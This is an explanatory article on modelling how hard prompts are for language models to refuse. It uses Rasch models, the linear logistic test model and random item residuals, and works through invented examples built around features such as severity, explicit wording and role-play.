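# Explanatory item response models of refusal: predicting how hard a prompt is to refuse from its features

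## What does it mean for a prompt to be hard to refuse?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and the companies that build these models train them to refuse some requests. Almost all models refuse a plain request for help with a burglary, and almost none refuse a request for a bread recipe. Between these extremes are many prompts that some models refuse and others answer.

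Psychologists and educational testers developed item response theory, a branch of statistics, for exams and questionnaires. It places every test taker and every test question (an "item") on one shared scale. For refusal, the test takers are language models, the items are prompts, and a prompt's position on the scale is its refusal difficulty. An explanatory item response model predicts that position from features of the prompt: how severe the harm would be, how explicit the wording is, whether a role-play surrounds the request, and which subject it belongs to.

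The data form a response matrix, a table of models by prompts with a 1 for each refusal and a 0 for each answer. Here is an invented example.

| | Burglary plan | Threatening letter | Lock picking | "Killing" a stuck computer process | Bread recipe | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
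| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |

Suppose one evaluator tries only the last three prompts on Model B, and another tries only the first three on Model C. B refuses one of its three prompts and C refuses two. C looks twice as strict as B, even though C answers every prompt that B answers and also the one about lock picking. A raw refusal rate depends on both how strict the model is and which prompts it was given.

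The same thing happens with real data. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public suite of safety tests. One pool of models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on each of three datasets of harmful requests, but 67% on a fourth, HarmBench. A developer who reported only the first three would seem to have a far stricter product than one who reported only HarmBench.

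### The Rasch model and its two-parameter extension

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest remedy in 1960. Each test taker gets one number, each item gets one number, and only the difference between them matters:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the language model's refusal propensity, and b is the prompt's refusal difficulty, or item location. Most of the literature calls θ an "ability", a term from exams. Wilson and De Boeck prefer "propensity" as the general term in *Descriptive and explanatory item response models*, and it suits refusal better because a model that refuses more is not always performing better.

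If a language model has θ = 1 and the threatening letter has b = −1, the difference θ − b is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the chance of a refusal is 1/1.135, or 88%. If the computer-process prompt has b = 2, the difference for the same model is −1, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the chance is 1/3.72, or 27%. When θ equals b, the chance is one half, so b is the propensity at which a model refuses the prompt half the time.

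The 27% chance of refusal makes sense as a rate across many pairings of a model and a prompt. Among pairings with this same gap between θ and b, about 27 in 100 end in a refusal, even though a given model may reply to a given prompt the same way every time. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) lists this as a difference from human test takers, since language models are often deterministic when the randomness of their output is turned off.

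The Rasch model assumes that every prompt separates strict from permissive models equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and gives each prompt a discrimination, a:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 2, the two chances above move apart, to 98% and 12%. With a = 0.5, they move closer, to 73% and 38%. The halfway point stays at b in both cases.

When prompts differ in slope (a) as well as difficulty (b), which of two prompts is harder to refuse can depend on the language model. Suppose one prompt is steep (a = 2, b = 0) and another is flat (a = 0.5, b = 0.5). A strict model at θ = 1 refuses the steep prompt 88% of the time and the flat one 56%. A permissive model at θ = −1 refuses the steep prompt 12% of the time and the flat one 32%. Under the Rasch model, all prompts have the same slope, so b alone ranks them in the same order for every language model.

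The more complicated model, in which discrimination varies between prompts, fits the data better. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted both models to results from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. The Rasch model is therefore a deliberate simplification here, attractive because it is the one in which "hard to refuse" has a single meaning.

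### Logits, odds ratios and the zero point

The odds of a refusal are the chance of a refusal divided by the chance of an answer. For the threatening letter they are about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, the same 2 that came from subtracting b from θ. The Rasch equation, rearranged, is just this:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left-hand side is the log-odds, measured in logits. Raising θ by one logit multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(1), about 2.72, whatever the starting odds. The change in the refusal rate depends on the starting rate, so the same one-logit increase takes it from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%.

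An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another. For two language models given the same prompt, it is exp(θ₁ − b) / exp(θ₂ − b), which simplifies to exp(θ₁ − θ₂). The prompt's difficulty, b, cancels, a property that Truong and Koyejo present as the core of Rasch's idea of measurement. Likewise, the odds ratio for two prompts given to one language model is exp(b₂ − b₁), because θ cancels. This solves the problem with Models B and C. If the Rasch model holds and the prompts already have positions on a common scale, the estimated difference in θ between two language models does not depend on which prompts each was given, apart from sampling error.

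Taking the natural logarithm of a published odds ratio converts it to logits. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a cue that explicitly marked a harmful English prompt as part of an evaluation multiplied the odds of refusal by 2.17, compared with a deployment cue. That is an increase of 0.77 logits, which would raise a prompt's refusal rate from 50% to 68%.

Logits are unreliable when one of the two outcomes is rare, because differences between them then depend on very few responses. In the same study, the language models refused benign English prompts only 1.5% to 2.8% of the time, and the odds ratios that compare Indic languages with this low rate are large and imprecise. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, had the same problem with unsafe responses. On a benchmark of 1,000 adversarial dialogues, 67 of 77 language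 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated positions ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. They rightly count this as a gain in resolution, but the difference between scores of 95.7% and 99.9% is 43 unsafe responses versus one, and one more unsafe response from the safer model would halve its odds of a safe response.

Ekstrand, Westergren and colleagues (2022) explain in *Transformation of Rasch model logits for enhanced interpretability* that a respondent with the lowest or highest possible total has an infinite location. The same is true of items. In the invented matrix, every model refuses the burglary plan and none refuses the bread recipe, so neither prompt has a finite b. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such prompts before fitting. This is sensible, but it excludes the clearest cases of refusal and compliance from the analysis.

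The zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. Analysts therefore choose a zero by convention. Wilson and De Boeck set the average respondent to zero, while Ekstrand and colleagues describe the common practice of setting the average item to zero. A θ of 0 does not mean that a language model never refuses, and θ values from two studies can be compared only if the studies share some prompts or models that link their scales.

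Student and Read (2025), in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, compare an interval scale to Celsius, where the zero is a convention but four degrees are the same amount anywhere on the thermometer. Equal differences in logits always multiply the odds by equal factors, but it is a stronger claim that they also represent equal amounts of some underlying reluctance. That claim requires the data to fit the Rasch model well, and according to *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), even a good fit does not automatically establish it. Researchers rarely check it. The check that Student and Read studied had little power with 250 respondents and worked consistently with 1,000. Even Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had only 192 language models, fewer than 250, so for refusal the stronger claim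 is for now an assumption.

### Which way the scale points

The term "difficulty" also comes from exams, and it can mislead because a prompt that is hard to refuse is not necessarily dangerous. When a refusal is scored as 1, a high difficulty b means that few language models refuse the prompt. The bread recipe is therefore the hardest prompt in the matrix to refuse, and the burglary plan is the easiest.

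Published studies often code the outcome differently. If a study records a 1 for the opposite of a refusal, the chance of a refusal is one minus the chance in its equation, and a line of algebra gives

1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a((−θ) − (−b))))

So the conversion is to change the sign of both θ and b and to leave a alone.

| The study records a 1 when the language model … | Signs of θ and b | What the conversion cannot repair |
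|---|---|---|
| refuses | keep | nothing |
| responds safely to a harmful prompt | keep | a safe reply need not be a refusal |
| complies with a harmful prompt ("attack success") | change both | an attack can fail because the answer was useless |
| answers a harmless prompt | change both | an evasive answer may count either way |

Spagliardi and colleagues use the safe-response coding, so a high b means that even fairly safe models may respond unsafely. For open requests for harmful help, a higher b also means that the prompt is harder to refuse. But one of their benchmarks is a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, where "unsafe" means choosing the correct answer, so changing the sign of b does not produce a refusal scale. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give a 1 to whatever response the benchmark rewards. Their values for harmful requests therefore need no change, but those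 for OR-Bench-Hard, a set of benign prompts that look harmful, need their sign reversed.

A logistic regression coefficient usually gives the amount a feature adds to the log-odds of refusal. Prompts that are refused more often have a lower b, so the feature weight η, which is the change in b, is that coefficient with its sign reversed. For example, the evaluation cue that added 0.77 to the log-odds of refusal has a weight of −0.77.

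If every refusal is scored as 1, harmful and harmless prompts can be placed on the same difficulty scale. Harmful requests fall at the low end, plainly innocent ones at the high end, and those that only look harmful in between. The data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give some support for a shared scale, since the language models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more benign ones.

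A single θ, however, can't measure how well a language model tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose that, given equal numbers of each, one model refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, while another refuses 70% and 30%. Both refuse half of all the prompts. In the Rasch model, the total number of refusals carries all the information about θ, so both get the same θ, although most people would much rather use the first. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures readiness to refuse separately from the ability to tell the prompts apart. It uses signal detection theory, which converts each refusal rate to a position on the normal curve. The gap between the two positions measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and their average determines the threshold for refusing. The two models in the example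 have the same threshold, but the gap is 2.56 for the first and 1.05 for the second. Refusal propensity is closely related to the threshold, so a high value shows that a model refuses readily but not that it refuses the right prompts.

### Describing a prompt's difficulty and explaining it

The Rasch model gives each prompt one free number, b, which the analyst estimates from the refusals the prompt drew. The 398 HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analysed would get 398 separate values of b. These values can show that a threatening letter is two logits easier to refuse than lock picking, but not why, and they can't be used to predict the difficulty of a prompt that no language model has yet seen. Wilson and De Boeck call the Rasch model "doubly descriptive" because it also gives each respondent a number without explaining where that number comes from.

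An item-explanatory model predicts b from properties that many prompts share. The two-logit gap might then break down into parts for severity and explicit wording, and the same weights would yield a predicted b for a new prompt once someone had coded its features. Smits and Moore, in *Latent item predictors with fixed effects*, draw this contrast between the descriptive Rasch model and the linear logistic test model, the classic explanatory one. An analyst can also predict θ from a language model's developer or size, or predict both b and θ at once. *Item Response Theory* (2021) describes the whole family of explanatory models as a union of two traditions, the measurement of individuals and the regression analysis of what drives an outcome. "Explain" is meant statistically here, so a feature that predicts difficulty need not cause the refusal.

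Explanatory work on refusal is very recent. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2023) used the words of a prompt to predict whether ChatGPT would refuse it, and *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) used logistic regression to study the sources of false refusals. But no published study appears to have fitted a standard linear logistic test model to refusals of prompts coded for all of severity, explicit wording, role-play and subject domain. The most similar models are mixed-effects and multi-group models from 2026.

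## How does a linear logistic test model compute difficulty from prompt features?

The linear logistic test model (LLTM) computes a prompt's refusal difficulty by adding up the contributions of its features. It comes from research on why some test questions are harder than others. Scheiblechner proposed it in 1972 for a logic test and broke the questions down into operations such as negation, conjunction and permutation. Gerhard Fischer formalised the model in 1973 (Mair, Hatzinger and Maier, *Extended Rasch Modeling*).

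*Linear Logistic Test Modeling with R* (Baghaei and Kubinger, 2015) describes Fischer's example of a calculus test. Fischer listed eight rules needed to answer its 29 questions, such as the product rule, the quotient rule and the derivative of sin(x). He estimated a difficulty for each rule, then computed each question's difficulty from the rules it needed. Six of the eight rules contributed significantly, and the computed difficulties correlated at 0.87 with those from the Rasch model.

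For refusal, the arithmetic is the same, but features of the prompt replace the calculus rules. The analogy is loose because the product rule is a step that a student carries out, while severity of harm is a property of the prompt and not a step that a language model carries out.

### The formula and a worked example

The model keeps the Rasch equation, in which the log-odds of refusal equal θ − b, and adds an equation for b:

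b_i = c + q_i1 η_1 + q_i2 η_2 + … + q_ip η_p

Here i is the prompt and p is the number of features. Each q is the prompt's value on one feature, which the analyst fixes before looking at the responses. Each η is the weight of one feature, which the analyst estimates from the responses. The constant c is the refusal difficulty of a prompt with a value of zero on every feature.

In an invented example, severity runs from level 0 to level 3, and explicit wording and role-play are each absent (0) or present (1). The constant is 1.0. The weights are −0.8 for each level of severity, −0.5 for explicit wording and +1.1 for role-play, so role-play makes a prompt harder to refuse and the other two features, with their negative weights, make it easier. The design matrix, Q, is the table of feature values, shown here for six prompts with the constant beside it.

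| Prompt | Constant | Severity | Explicit wording | Role-play | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1.9 |

For prompt 3, the sum is 1.0 − 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.1. Prompt 4 has the same severity and explicit wording but is set inside a role-play, so its b is −1.1 + 1.1 = 0.0. The weights can also predict b for an untested prompt. For example, an explicit request of severity 1 inside a role-play should have b = 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 1.1 = 0.8.

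The Rasch equation then turns each b into a chance of refusal for a language model with a given refusal propensity, θ.

| θ of the language model | Refuses prompt 3 | Refuses prompt 4 (role-play) | Drop in percentage points | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 21 | 1.1 |
| −0.5 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 27 | 1.1 |

In this example, role-play has the same weight for all three language models by construction, so it lowers each model's log-odds of refusal by 1.1. But their refusal rates fall by between 3 and 27 percentage points. Comparing only the rates would therefore make role-play seem much more effective on permissive models.

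### What a weight means depends on the other columns

A feature weight is the change in b for one more unit of that feature while the other columns stay the same, so it depends on how those columns are coded. Suppose a second analyst thinks that fiction makes a request less serious and codes severity one level lower whenever there is a role-play. Prompts 4 and 5 now have severities of 1 and 2. The responses and every b stay the same, but the weight for role-play falls from 1.1 to 0.3, because the lower severity code already accounts for 0.8 of the shift. Prompt 4 becomes 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.0, as before. The two versions fit any data equally well, so no statistical test can choose between them. Bechger, Verstralen and Verhelst (2000), in *Equivalent Linear Logistic Test Models*, proved that any LLTM can be specified in infinitely many equivalent ways. A published weight for role-play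 is therefore hard to interpret without the rules for coding severity.

A single weight of −0.8 per severity level also assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, so going from 0 to 1 changes b by as much as going from 2 to 3. Fischer had a similar problem with his calculus test. He first entered how many times each question required each rule, and some rules came out with negative difficulties, as if needing them made a question easier. He reasoned that a student who has mastered a rule can apply it again with no added difficulty, so he replaced the counts with zeros and ones, and all the difficulties came out positive. An analyst who doubts that severity levels are evenly spaced can give each step its own weight, as the software guide *Explanatory Rasch models* recommends for ordered features. In the example, this would replace one severity weight with three.

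Wrong entries in Q also distort the estimated weights. In simulations by Frank Baker, which Baghaei and Kubinger summarise, the errors were large, especially when most of Q was zeros. Sample size made little difference, so testing more language models would not make up for badly coded prompts.

### When the data cannot separate the weights

Some design matrices do not determine a unique set of weights. If every explicit prompt in a dataset is also a role-play, and every role-play is explicit, the two columns are identical and only the sum of their weights can be estimated, which is −0.5 + 1.1 = 0.6. Weights of 0.1 and 0.5 would predict the same refusals. For the weights to be unique, Q, together with its column of ones for the constant, must have full column rank, which means that no column can be a weighted sum of the others.

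This check has to include the constant c. If every prompt in the dataset is explicit, the explicit column is a column of ones, and its weight can't be separated from c. Baghaei and Kubinger therefore advise removing any operation that all the questions share. They also warn against a test in which each question needs exactly one of four operations. The four columns are distinct, but they add up to a column of ones, so raising all four weights by 1 and lowering c by 1 leaves every computed difficulty unchanged.

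Subject domain has this structure if each prompt belongs to one domain. The usual solution is to leave one domain out as the reference and read the other weights as differences from it. Even then, severity is a weighted sum of the domain columns if all prompts in a domain have the same severity, for example 3 for weapons and 1 for insults. No estimation method can then separate the effects of domain and severity, so at least some domains have to include both mild and severe requests.

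An analyst can isolate the effect of one feature by giving each language model the same request in two versions, with and without that feature. Psychometricians use this approach to study whether a question becomes harder late in a test. They treat the question in each position as a separate "virtual item", whose difficulty is the question's own difficulty plus an effect of the position. With 50 requests, each in a plain version and a role-play version, there would be 100 virtual prompts. Q would have columns that identify the request and one more column for role-play. The weight for role-play would then depend only on comparisons between the two versions of the same request, and the analyst would not need to code any request's severity or domain. However, such a model doesn't explain why the requests themselves differ in difficulty.

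### Estimating the weights

Each language model's θ is unknown, so conditional maximum likelihood removes it from the estimation. In the Rasch model, a language model's total number of refusals contains all the information about θ. Given that total, which prompts it refused depends only on the prompts' difficulties.

Prompts 3 and 4 show how this works. Take only the language models that refuse exactly one of the two. The chance that the refused prompt is number 3, the plain one, is

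exp(−b₃) / (exp(−b₃) + exp(−b₄)) = exp(1.1) / (exp(1.1) + exp(0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75

This holds for strict and permissive language models alike, because θ cancels. The same formula can be used to estimate the weight of role-play from observed refusals. If 40 language models refuse exactly one of the pair, 30 only the plain version and 10 only the role-play, the estimated weight is ln(30/10), or 1.1. Its standard error is the square root of 1/30 + 1/10, about 0.37, so a single pair of prompts gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.8. The formula for a pair is the same as in the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which ranks competitors from the results of their contests. Fischer discusses the equivalence in *The Linear Logistic Test Model* (1995).

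With more prompts, the numerator is the product of exp(−b) over the refused prompts, and the denominator is the sum of that product over every possible set of the same number of prompts. For prompts 1, 3 and 4, the values of exp(−b) are 0.37, 3.00 and 1.00. If a language model refuses exactly two of them, the products for the possible pairs are 1.11 (prompts 1 and 3), 0.37 (1 and 4) and 3.00 (3 and 4), so the probability that it refuses prompts 3 and 4 is 3.00/4.48, or 67%. Multiplying these probabilities across all the language models gives the conditional likelihood. The software replaces each b with its sum of feature weights and searches for the weights that maximize this likelihood.

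Language models that refuse every prompt, or none, contribute nothing here, because only one response pattern is possible for them. To estimate a free difficulty for every prompt, Mair and colleagues require that, however the prompts are divided into two groups, some language model has refused a prompt in the first group and answered one in the second. The invented matrix of Models A to D in the previous section fails this condition. No model in it refuses a harder prompt and answers an easier one, so the data contain no information about how far apart the prompts are in difficulty.

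Marginal maximum likelihood instead assumes that the propensities θ follow some distribution, usually a normal one, and averages the likelihood over it. It can keep language models that refuse every prompt or none. If the assumed distribution is right, the two methods agree in large samples, but if it is wrong, the marginal estimates can be biased. Bias seems a real risk for language models, because models from the same developer often resemble one another and a sample may therefore form clusters. A more obvious approach, estimating each θ as a separate parameter along with the weights, gives inconsistent estimates because each new language model adds another unknown.

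The marginal version is also an ordinary logistic regression with one addition, as De Boeck, Bakker and colleagues (2011) explain in *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function*. The analyst arranges the data with one row for each response, listing the language model, the prompt's features and a 1 or 0 for refusal. The regression then predicts refusal from the features, plus a random effect for each language model, which is a personal shift drawn from a normal curve. In the notation of the R package lme4 the formula is

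refusal ~ severity + explicit + roleplay + (1 | language_model)

The last term stands for θ. A language model that skipped some prompts has fewer rows. A regression on the log-odds of refusal reverses the signs, so the invented example would give an intercept of −1.0 and coefficients of 0.8, 0.5 and −1.1. Many existing studies are relevant because anyone who has regressed refusals on prompt features with a random effect for each language model has fitted an LLTM or a close relative, even if they called it something else.

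The example that De Boeck and colleagues work through resembles refusal more than a calculus test does, because it has no right answers. In a survey on verbal aggression, 316 people stated whether they would curse, scold or shout in four frustrating situations, and whether they would want to do so or actually do it. The 24 items cover every combination, so no feature is entangled with another. Actually doing it, as opposed to wanting to, lowered the log-odds of a yes by 0.71, and being to blame for the situation oneself lowered them by 1.06. For a respondent at θ = 0, the chance of wanting to curse when someone else is to blame is 85%. The chance of actually cursing when the respondent is to blame is 49%. (The fitted model also allowed for some unexplained variation between items, an extension of the basic LLTM.)

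### Testing the weights against free difficulties

The LLTM is a restricted Rasch model, because it forces the prompts' difficulties to follow from a few weights. A likelihood ratio test measures how much worse the data fit under the restriction. The statistic is

−2 ln(L_LLTM / L_Rasch)

where each L is the highest likelihood that the model in question can reach. If the LLTM is true, the statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of parameters that the restriction saves. With k prompts, the Rasch model has k − 1 free difficulties, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The LLTM has p weights. The difference is k − p − 1, which is 2 for the six prompts and three features of the invented example. Five features would leave zero degrees of freedom, and the LLTM would then reproduce any six difficulties exactly, however meaningless the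 features were.

Baghaei and Kubinger applied the whole procedure to a reading test. They coded 12 questions for four mental operations and analysed the answers of 1,550 applicants to doctoral programmes in Tehran. The log-likelihood was −8,290.0 for the Rasch model and −8,844.1 for the LLTM, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1,108. With 12 − 4 − 1 = 7 degrees of freedom, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 14.07, so the four operations did not account for the difficulties.

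De Boeck and colleagues compare the LLTM to a regression assumed to explain all of the variance, and note that it is "almost always rejected". This is partly because a large sample exposes even trivial departures from the model. When Chen, MacDonald and Leu analysed 2,612 Taiwanese students' answers to questions on fractions, the test rejected their LLTM even though its difficulties correlated at 0.95 with those estimated freely for each question.

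The likelihood ratio test sometimes rejects a true LLTM more often than it should. In *A Note on the Sampling Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test*, Alexandrowicz (2009) simulated data for which the LLTM was true and counted how often the test rejected it. The rate was close to the intended 5% for most of the design matrices he tried, but about 10% for one with 16 items and 12 columns, where many of the columns were near copies of each other. He recommends running the same simulation on one's own design matrix before trusting a rejection.

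For refusals, the opposite mistake of accepting a wrong LLTM is at least as likely. A typical study has far fewer language models than the reading test had applicants, and often more prompts than language models. The test then has little power, and the chi-square approximation may be inaccurate because it assumes many respondents and a fixed number of items. *Explanatory Rasch models* notes that a non-significant result does not establish the explanation. Passing the test with 30 language models is therefore only weak evidence for an LLTM.

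The correlation between predicted and freely estimated difficulties measures how large the failure is. In the reading test it was 0.58, which means that the four operations accounted for about 34% of the variance. Fischer's 0.87 corresponds to 76%, and the 0.95 for fractions to 90%. Reporting this figure beside the test is more informative than either alone, but it has weaknesses of its own:

- It ignores the size of the predicted differences. If every prediction were half as far from the average as it should be, the correlation would not change. Plotting the two sets of difficulties against a 45-degree line reveals the error.
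- It depends on the range of the prompts. A set that runs from bread recipes to burglary plans will produce a higher correlation than a set of uniformly borderline requests, with the same weights.
- It can fall short of 1 even when the LLTM is exactly true, because the free difficulties contain sampling error. In one set of simulations for *Explanatory Rasch models*, with 300 to 2,000 respondents and items that had more than two response categories, a true model accounted for between 87% and 99% of the variance on average.

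After a rejection, the natural next step is to look for missing features, which are sometimes mundane. Kubinger's analysis of a university statistics exam failed when he used only the statistical operations each question required, but succeeded once he added each question's position in the booklet and text length. Prompts also differ in length and other surface properties that an analyst interested in severity might not think to code. But a feature chosen because it improves the fit may do so only in that sample, so Baghaei and Kubinger insist on confirming it with new data.

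### Interactions between features

The formula adds the contributions of the features, so role-play raises b by 1.1 however severe the request is. That may be wrong, because role-play could have a large effect on a mildly harmful request and a small effect on one that nearly every language model refuses. The analyst can allow for this by adding a column to Q for severity multiplied by role-play. The model is still an LLTM, because b is still a weighted sum of columns. *Estimating Explanatory Extensions of Dichotomous and Polytomous Rasch Models* (2021), a software tutorial, presents such interactions as a standard option.

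Suppose, again with invented numbers, that role-play now has a weight of 1.7 and the new column a weight of −0.3. Role-play then raises b by 1.7 at severity 0, by 1.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.1 at severity 2, and by 0.8 at severity 3. The interaction also means that each level of severity lowers b by 0.8 in a plain prompt and by 1.1 in a role-play.

The weight of 1.7 is the effect of role-play at severity 0, where the added column is zero, and not an average effect. If the analyst counted severity from level 2 instead, the weight would be 1.1, although the prompts and predictions would be the same. Weights from a study with interactions therefore can't be compared with weights from a study without them until one knows which value of each feature is coded as zero.

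Estimating an interaction between role-play and severity also requires a dataset with role-plays at two or more levels of severity, as well as plain prompts. Four features already give six possible pairs, so testing them all makes chance findings more likely.

### What has to be true for the sum to work

Interaction terms relax the additivity assumption, but only for the pairs of features the analyst includes. The other three assumptions are harder to fix within the model.

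The LLTM inherits the assumption of equal discrimination from the Rasch model. It explains Rasch difficulties, which is of little use if they describe the responses badly. Baghaei and Kubinger checked the Rasch model's fit before fitting their LLTM by comparing the difficulties estimated from low scorers with those from high scorers, and found no significant difference. Equal discrimination is harder to justify for refusal data, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected it on all eight of their safety benchmarks.

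Discrimination can vary systematically with the features under study. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Polytomous Explanatory Item Response Models for Item Discrimination*, analysed four surveys in which adults rated the social and emotional skills of 1,000 preschool children. On two of the surveys, negatively framed items, such as "bullies others", separated the children significantly less sharply than positively framed ones. One survey switched from positive to negative items partway through, which let the researchers estimate that the switch reduced discrimination by about 30%.

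If role-play did the same to prompt 4, the prompt's discrimination would be 0.7 and its b would stay at 0.0. The log-odds of refusal would then fall by 1.25 for the language model at θ = 0.5, from 1.6 to 0.35, and by 0.95 for the one at θ = −0.5, from 0.6 to −0.35. No single weight for role-play would be correct, and the estimate would depend on which language models were in the sample. Standard regression software can't estimate discriminations, which is one reason most explanatory studies assume they are equal.

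The LLTM assumes one dimension, so a single number, θ, captures everything about a language model that matters for refusal. Two language models with the same θ must have the same chance of refusing any given prompt. Letting discrimination vary doesn't relax this assumption, because a higher θ still implies a higher chance of refusal on every prompt. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes an alternative that also gives each language model and each item a location in a shared space, and lets the distance between them affect the response. This approach can represent one system that is unusually strict about weapons and another that is unusually strict about medical advice. An LLTM fitted to both would average over these differences and describe neither system accurately.

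The LLTM's most demanding assumption is that the coded features explain difficulty completely. Dunn, Skidmore and Rogers (2026), in *When measurement meets machine learning*, describe this as assuming zero prediction error. In the invented example, every explicit request of severity 2 without a role-play must have a b of exactly −1.1, whether it concerns a forged prescription or a threatening letter. Real prompts with the same codes will surely differ in difficulty. The estimated weights may still be roughly right, but their standard errors will be too small because the LLTM treats hundreds of responses to a few prompts as independent evidence about a feature.

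## What if the features do not explain everything?

The LLTM fails most tests of fit because coded features rarely explain difficulty completely. De Boeck (2008) gives two reasons for this in *Random Item IRT Models*: theories about item features are imperfect, and difficulty may itself vary at random.

The effect on the standard errors matters more than the rejection. Suppose 100 language models answer 20 plain prompts and 20 different role-play prompts. The LLTM treats all 4,000 responses as evidence about role-play. But if several of the role-play prompts happen to be about subjects that language models rarely refuse, all 100 language models will refuse them less often, and the LLTM will attribute the difference to role-play, with too small a standard error. Psycholinguists had the same problem when they tested a few words and drew conclusions about a whole language. Herbert Clark called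 it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973, and De Boeck traces the statistical remedy to that debate.

### A residual for each prompt

The remedy is to add an error term to the formula for difficulty, as in ordinary regression:

b_i = c + q_i1 η_1 + q_i2 η_2 + … + q_ip η_p + ε_i

The residual, ε_i, is the difference between a prompt's difficulty and the difficulty that its features predict. The residuals follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance called the residual item variance. If that variance is zero, the formula reduces to the LLTM. The analyst estimates this variance along with the weights, instead of a free parameter for every prompt, because free parameters would absorb all the differences between prompts and leave nothing for the features to explain.

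This approach treats prompts as random draws, even though a benchmark's prompts are fixed. De Boeck gives two justifications. First, each combination of feature values defines a population of items. For example, a dataset contains only a few of the countless explicit requests of severity 2 without a role-play that people could write. Second, a distribution can express uncertainty about an item's difficulty even if nobody drew the items at random. An analyst who cares about particular prompts for their own sake should still give each one a fixed difficulty.

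The residuals must also be independent. Ten paraphrases of one request will share most of their residual, so counting them as ten separate draws would make the standard errors too small again. Adding a random effect for each family of paraphrases would correct this.

In *Models with item and item group predictors*, Janssen, Schepers and Peres (2004) fitted the LLTM to the verbal aggression survey with and without the residual. De Boeck repeated the analysis with other software and got matching results. His estimates are below, with standard errors in brackets. A positive weight means that fewer people said yes.

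| Feature | Weight in the LLTM | Weight with a residual |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it, compared with wanting to | 0.68 (0.06) | 0.71 (0.15) |
| Someone else is to blame | −1.03 (0.06) | −1.05 (0.15) |
| The behaviour blames someone | −1.35 (0.05) | −1.40 (0.12) |
| The behaviour expresses frustration | −0.70 (0.05) | −0.70 (0.12) |

The weights hardly change, but their standard errors more than double. All four effects are large enough to remain significant. A weight of 0.2 would lose significance, because it is more than three standard errors from zero in the first column but little more than one in the second. Adding the residual takes only one extra parameter and reduces the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 8,238 to 8,150, which is a clear improvement.

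A short calculation gives nearly the same standard errors. The residual item variance in the survey was 0.16, and 12 items concerned doing while 12 concerned wanting. The difference between two averages of 12 items has a standard error of √(0.16/12 + 0.16/12), or 0.16, from the residuals alone. Surveying more people would not reduce this error, because it depends only on the residual variance and the number of items.

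The same holds for refusal. With 20 plain prompts, 20 role-play prompts and a residual item variance of 1.8, the standard error of the role-play weight is at least √(1.8/20 + 1.8/20), or 0.42, however many language models the analyst tests. A weight of 1.1 would have a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.9. More prompts would narrow the interval. So would the paired design from the previous section, where the only remaining variation is how much role-play changes each prompt.

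Leaving out the residual also makes the weights too small. The randomness built into the logistic curve has a fixed variance of 3.29. De Boeck explains that unmodelled differences between items add to this randomness, so every effect shrinks relative to it. In the survey the shrinkage was slight, from 0.71 to 0.68. By a standard approximation, a residual item variance of 1.8 would divide every weight by √(1 + 0.35 × 1.8), or 1.28. The LLTM would then estimate a true role-play weight of 1.1 as about 0.86.

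Residuals may also be larger for some kinds of prompt than for others. De Boeck suspected that more unlisted circumstances affect what people do than what they want. The estimated residual variance was higher for doing (0.21, standard error 0.17) than for wanting (0.04, standard error 0.09), but the standard errors were too large to confirm the difference. Role-play prompts might have larger residuals than plain ones, because "role-play" covers many different stories, but detecting this would take far more than 24 prompts.

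### How much of the difference the features explain

The residual item variance gives a direct measure of how good an explanation is. The analyst fits the model twice, with and without the features, and compares the two variances:

explained variance = 1 − (item variance with features) / (item variance without features)

In the survey, the item variance was 1.28 without features and 0.16 with them, so the features explained 87.5% of it. This is close to the squared correlation between the predicted and freely estimated difficulties, which is 0.88 (the correlation is 0.94). Unlike the correlation, the variance estimates allow for sampling error in the free difficulties. But they still depend on how varied the prompts are, and they are imprecise when there are few items. De Boeck's estimate of 1.28, for example, had a standard error of about 0.4.

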